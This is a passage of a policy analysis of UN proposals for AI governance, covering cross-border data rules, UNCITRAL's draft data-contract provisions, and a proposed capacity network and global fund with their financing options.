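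Easier data flows across borders would help a start-up in Nairobi obtain foreign data, but they would also help foreign companies obtain Kenyan data and sell models trained on it back to Kenya. The Partnership warns that uniform rules for data flows could deepen existing inequalities, and prefers common technical standards that leave each country free to regulate access. The members' assurance that national data protection law would still apply partly addresses this concern, but it offers less protection in a country with weak laws or few people to enforce them.

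The members argue in paragraph 176 that, without a global framework, countries will compete for AI business by lowering their requirements for access to data and its use. The Partnership similarly fears that developers will train models wherever protection is weakest. Neither offers evidence of how often this happens. Even if they are right, a voluntary framework would do little to prevent it, because a developer that profits from lax rules has no reason to adopt stricter ones. The members' best precedent is UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce, but in commerce the buyer and seller both gain from predictable rules. With training data, the people who most need protection are often patients, authors or website users who never took part in the deal.

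### The Compact and the UN working group

States took up data governance in the Global Digital Compact three days after the final report, but they did not adopt the Advisory Body's framework. The Compact's fourth objective concerns responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance. In paragraph 48, which ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces, states asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on the subject and encouraged the group to report to the General Assembly by its 81st session, which opened in September 2026.

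The working group's composition is unusual for the UN. In March 2025, the Commission's leaders decided on 27 member states and 27 members from outside government, according to UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. The work took longer than they expected. The draft terms of reference from the CSTD (2025) allowed for at most five meetings by April 2026, but the group was still preparing its progress report when it scheduled its seventh meeting for 8 and 9 September.

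The working group's mandate covers four subjects, according to UNCTAD: fundamental principles, interoperability between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows. None of them mentions training data, but all four bear on it. Training a model on another country's health records, for example, raises questions about principles, compatible formats, who benefits, and moving data across borders. IT for Change's *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work* argues for linking the four subjects. IT for Change's director, Anita Gurumurthy, belongs to the working group.

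The discussion now includes AI, but apparently not as a separate subject. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a first draft of the progress report as recognising that AI systems depend on the quality and provenance of data. The Partnership urges the working group to address training data, synthetic data and data trusts specifically, which suggests that the draft did not cover them in much detail.

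### UNCITRAL's rules on data contracts

UNCITRAL's work is closer to the model agreements in Recommendation 6, but it predates them. Delegates debated a first revision of rules for data contracts in October 2023, the week before Guterres announced the Advisory Body. They considered a further version, UNCITRAL's *Default rules for data provision contracts (second revision)* (2024), soon after the Advisory Body's final report. The members cite UNCITRAL's earlier model laws in paragraph 173 but do not mention this project, which would have been an obvious starting point for the model agreements.

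UNCITRAL's *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026) sets default rules that apply where a contract doesn't cover a point. A supplier must provide data of the agreed quantity and quality, comply with the law in providing it, and make sure that no third-party claim it knows of prevents the recipient from using the data. These duties could give a developer some assurance about provenance. However, the word "origin", in a list of characteristics for judging the data, was still in square brackets in February 2026, meaning that delegates had not settled it.

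According to UNCITRAL's accompanying note, the rules would cover data pools and exchanges with an intermediary, so they could apply to some data trusts. The rules would also let the recipient use the data for any lawful purpose, by any means and for an unlimited time, unless the contract states otherwise. A hospital that forgot to restrict AI training in its contract could therefore have allowed it, although privacy and copyright law would still apply.

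Delegates have discussed training data directly, but only in passing. In June 2026, at an informal meeting on suppliers who play a minimal part in a transaction, someone raised the case of a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop an AI model. According to UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026), one view was that the rules would not cover this case because the publisher does not really "provide" data, and that covering it would logically mean covering every contract for data processing. If that view prevails, the rules will leave out one of the most important kinds of deal for training data.

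As an example of a minimal supplier, the same paper describes a farming company whose tractors collect data on soil and crops, which the company passes to a firm that services the machines. The company may be unable to check the data, so it would seem unfair to make it guarantee the quality. UNCITRAL's staff suggest that such suppliers should also not have to assure recipients that the data is lawful to provide and use. That would be reasonable for the farm, but it would leave a gap in the chain of provenance that the Advisory Body wanted developers to be able to document.

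ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL*, by observers from a legal research centre, reports that the responsible working group was still completing the rules when the full Commission met in June and July 2026. Delegates were due to return to the text in Vienna in October. They had yet to choose between a model law and a legislative guide, neither of which would bind a country that did not enact it. In either form, the rules would apply only where someone had agreed to supply data. They would not cover data taken from public websites whose owners signed no contract with the developer, which makes up much of the data behind today's largest models.

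## The capacity development network and the global fund

The Advisory Body's fourth and fifth recommendations, for a capacity development network and a global fund, address shortages of skills and of computing power for training models, which better rules for data would not fix. States have taken up both ideas, but the fund was still a proposal in early 2026.

### How the two would fit together

The network would link centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region (paragraph 151). The centres would give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, compute, training data and sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing a system before its public release. They would also teach officials how to govern AI, run online courses, and temporarily place promising people in universities or technology companies. Some of these centres already exist. The UN AI Advisory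 Body names the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched, as a possible starting point. The proposed AI office would connect the centres and help broker compute between them.

The fund would collect money and in-kind contributions, such as computing time, models or training courses that companies provide below the market price. It would distribute part of this through the network and monitor the results independently. Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on its board.

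The network could start without the fund, since existing centres can already share courses and idle machines. But countries with nothing to contribute would then depend on the goodwill of others, and the members wanted the fund to help those countries.

### A farming adviser, step by step

In box 13, the members describe a model that trains farmers in their local language. Their recommendations suggest how such a project might go, though they do not set out an application procedure. For example, an agronomist and two programmers might want to build a phone service that answers farmers' questions in a language with few written texts.

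1. The team applies to the nearest centre for compute. If that centre is full, the AI office helps it find time at another.
2. It chooses an open model that already handles related languages, perhaps from the fund's own repository.
3. It gathers local material, such as recorded questions, planting calendars and advice that agronomists have checked. The fund might pay for some of this, because box 13 includes data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build.
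4. It fine-tunes the model on shared machines during an allotted time slot, for a fee that goes towards their upkeep.
5. It tests the result in the sandbox. Agronomists ask questions whose answers they know and check, for example, that the model never recommends a dangerous dose of pesticide. If it does, the team corrects the data and trains again.

The fourth step can be cheap. A team that rents eight high-end chips for two days at $3 per chip per hour, a fairly typical price in 2024, would pay about $1,150, far less than it would spend on staff and data.

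The plan gives little detail about what happens next. A popular service needs compute every day to answer questions, but Recommendation 5(a) covers shared computing only for training and fine-tuning. Recommendation 4 also mentions "applying" models, which might include running them, though probably not indefinitely for 100,000 farmers. A model small enough to run on a phone would avoid most of this need for compute. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) argues for such "small AI", citing tools that already help doctors analyse health data and small businesses reach customers.

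### From generic medicines to a model repository

The idea for the repository in the second step first appeared in paragraph 22 of the interim report, where the Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence suggested that repositories of adaptable models "could be the equivalent of generic medicines". A generic medicine is a copy of a drug whose patent has expired or whose owner has licensed it. Its manufacturer can sell it cheaply because another company has already paid for the research. Users of an open model similarly avoid the cost of the original training.

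The comparison with generic drugs is imperfect. A patient can just swallow a pill, but running a model takes chips, electricity and often further training. A drug regulator also checks that a generic matches the original before anyone sells it, and no equivalent authority checks models.

The final report covers the repository in one line, Recommendation 5(e), which proposes "a repository of AI models and curated data sets for the SDGs". This wording does not require the models to be open. Since companies could contribute models at a discount, the repository might include some that users cannot download or alter.

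The members do not say who would decide which models enter the repository, what tests or licence terms would apply, or who would withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. The fund's board is the obvious candidate, with advice from the scientific panel, but its company members could be judging their own products or their competitors'. A basic check of quality and licence would probably be enough for a small farming model. Accepting the most capable models would draw the UN into the dispute over open release, because the repository would distribute them under the UN's name.

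### A "distributed-CERN"

Both reports also use CERN as a model. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share machines that few of them could build alone. The advisory body imagines a "distributed-CERN" for AI, spread across many countries and regions. This would differ a good deal from CERN, whose main accelerator is in one place, because the body wanted the network to build up national centres rather than concentrate hardware, talent and data (paragraph 153).

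A distributed network suits small models better than large ones. Training a very large model across distant centres is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results over comparatively slow connections, but hundreds of separate fine-tuning jobs can each run wherever a machine is free. The members hoped to use idle capacity, but they acknowledged in paragraph 136 that different kinds of hardware are hard to combine and that urgent work such as weather forecasting must keep its priority.

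CERN's member states owe annual contributions based on the size of their economies, while the AI fund would rely on voluntary gifts. This is another advantage for CERN, which the advisory body's members do not discuss.

### Safety measures

The members wanted risk assessment and safety testing to be part of the shared training infrastructure (paragraph 148). In paragraph 161, they suggested the fund could support a "governance stack" for security and safety testing, which seems to mean a common set of tools and procedures for everyone who uses the fund's resources. This would help a team of three people, who could hardly develop such tests themselves.

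Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the new data is harmless. Testing a model when it enters the repository is therefore not enough, and each team would need to test its own fine-tuned version.

Shared compute also gives the network some control that a public download does not, because a centre can refuse to train a suspicious model. The members do not say when it should refuse. The centre loses this control once a user takes the finished weights elsewhere, so it would mostly deter people who have no other source of compute.

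### What the money would buy

In box 8, the members estimate the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. This amount would have to cover talent, data and collaboration as well as compute. They note that the total is less than 1 per cent of private AI investment in 2023.

It is also very little by the standards of large models. Footnote 37 mentions a company in the Global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a language model. At $3 an hour, that would rent more than 10,000 chips for all three months. The table compares several budgets with this run.

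| Budget | Amount | Equivalent in $70 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint SDG Fund, a UN development fund, income in 2023 | $57.7 million | Less than 1 |
| Global fund for AI, low estimate for one year | $350 million | 5 |
| Global fund for AI, high estimate for one year | $1 billion | About 14 |

The members therefore do not promise compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire" (paragraph 159). They want to put "a floor under the AI divide", and box 13 describes a minimum of shared infrastructure for small and medium-sized models. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the divide can keep widening above that minimum. Since 2024, newer chips have made each calculation cheaper, while the leading developers have moved to larger training runs. The same budget should now buy more fine-tuning but a smaller share of the compute needed to train a leading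 model.

According to the footnote, the company would also have paid many times less if it had owned its chips instead of renting them. This is plausible only if the owner keeps the chips busy for years after the run, which a single start-up might struggle to do. It would be easier for a shared centre with a queue of users.

Even the low estimate was ambitious for the UN. It was six times what the Joint SDG Fund received from around 16 donors in 2023, and more than the $223 million that UN bodies had received through that fund since 2017. Companies had given the fund $83,155 over the same period.

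### How far open models alone would help

The August 2024 survey of barriers in poorer countries gives some support to this emphasis on basic capacity. Respondents rated poor technological infrastructure highest, averaging 4.46 out of 5, followed by lack of compute at 4.44. Three talent problems came next: training people to develop new models (4.38), keeping them from moving abroad (4.37), and training people to apply existing models (4.30). The two data barriers followed, and lack of access to existing models came only eighth of the 13 barriers, at 3.93.

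An open model directly removes only that eighth barrier, though it also reduces the need for compute and expertise. Respondents may have worried more about other things because anyone could already download capable models in August 2024, so their answers don't show that open models matter little. Still, a country without reliable electricity or anyone who can fine-tune a model gets little from a free download.

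The survey is thin evidence for the exact order, because only about 70 of the more than 1,000 people invited answered these questions. The general picture is still credible. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good*, based partly on 13 expert interviews, lists 60 possible barriers to socially useful AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, and a free model could remove only some of them.

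### The 2025 financing plan

In the Global Digital Compact, states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's proposal into account, but they did not create the fund. Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, marks this milestone as completed, but the milestone was to submit a report, not to raise money.

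Guterres proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion for a first group of countries over two to four years. This is similar in size to the members' 2024 estimate, which was annual and would come to between $700 million and $4 billion over the same period. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, the new sum would give each about $11 million to $33 million, less than half the cost of the $70 million training run.

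The plan is more precise than the Advisory Body's about who should benefit. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and would focus on the bottom two, where private investors expect little return. The aim is a "minimum irreducible" capacity in skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would have a time limit and an exit plan.

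The plan also explains what an AI fund might learn from health financing. The final report had cited Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as examples, but drew no specific lessons from them. According to the United Nations, the Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Countries design their own programmes, independent experts review them, and further payments depend on results. An AI fund could similarly release money when a country had trained a certain number of people or opened a working computing centre. Choosing good targets is difficult because a country can buy chips and publish a strategy without anyone using either.

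Donor governments make legally binding pledges to Gavi for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank turns them into bonds so that Gavi gets the money from investors at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. UN staff suggest that similar bonds could pay for data centres. Bonds seem less suited to data centres than to vaccines, because donors might still be paying for chips long after they were obsolete. Bonds would make more sense for buildings, power supplies and education.

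Another idea is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year this way would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion in transactions. The plan cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That averages roughly $130 million a year, well below the Advisory Body's low estimate. Participating governments also required passengers to pay the charge, while the platforms would be donating.

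The plan keeps little of the proposed model repository. UN staff praise open models as a way to avoid licensing and development costs, but the repository they describe would hold AI use cases. This would be safer and easier to run than a repository of models, though the farming team would still have to find its model elsewhere.

### Where the fund and the network stand

In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at an AI summit in New Delhi. At the Global Dialogue in July, he named capacity as one of four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Shortly before that meeting, nbcnews.na reported that he would soon present proposals to help countries build their capacity. This suggests that much of the plan still lacked an agreed form nearly two years after the final report. In November, at a summit in Barbados, he called for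 talks on a framework for managing AI's risks. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December. Raising the money will therefore largely be his successor's job.

The network has changed too. In the 2025 plan, Guterres invited states to create centres and offer them to a "United Nations-supported network". This makes each host responsible for its own centre and lets the network grow without a large UN budget, but it favours countries that can already afford a centre. Some of the training already exists, such as the courses that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)'s AI Skills Coalition offers with 50 partners. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also records proposals to go further, with global compute funds, regional training hubs and an "AI commons" of shared infrastructure.

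The largest powers disagree about the UN's role. In March 2024, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that had more than 120 co-sponsors. But in September 2025, under a new administration, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A voluntary fund would not control anyone's AI, but a government that holds this view is unlikely to be a major donor.

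China sponsored the Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building and has since developed its own channel, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. The organization could complement a UN fund or compete with it for money and attention.

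Members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, have different needs, though the group seems a natural supporter of the fund. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), by two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes growing differences in AI capacity among developing countries. A fund for the bottom two tiers would offer little to a member such as India or Brazil, which might prefer help with larger models.

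### Scale, duplication and company gifts

The objection that the fund would be too small is stronger against the hope of reducing concentrated power than against the floor itself. The fund could pay for a great many projects like the farming adviser, but even $3 billion would barely change countries' shares of the world's data centre capacity. According to the World Bank, high-income countries hosted 77 per cent of co-location capacity (space that operators rent to other companies) in June 2025, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent.

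Duplication is a more practical worry. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership had already invested $10.7 billion in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, mainly in broadband, public digital systems and data. In 2025, a summit of African countries resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund. UN staff warn that new funds could compete with each other and duplicate administration. They propose a platform where donors would share their plans every quarter and agree on common ways to measure results. They also note that many announcements lack a clear source of money, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent ones. This is a good argument for filling specific gaps, and the donor platform would be useful even if the fund never opened.

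Dependence on companies is harder to avoid. UN staff suggest that companies could offer services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A start-up that builds its service on free cloud credits may be unable to leave when the credits run out. To limit companies' influence, the plan calls for publishing all contributions and giving smaller donors and civil society an advisory group. Open models also offer protection, because a team with its own copy of the weights can move to another supplier. The fund could require donated models to be downloadable wherever that was safe, but neither the Advisory Body nor the 2025 plan proposes this.
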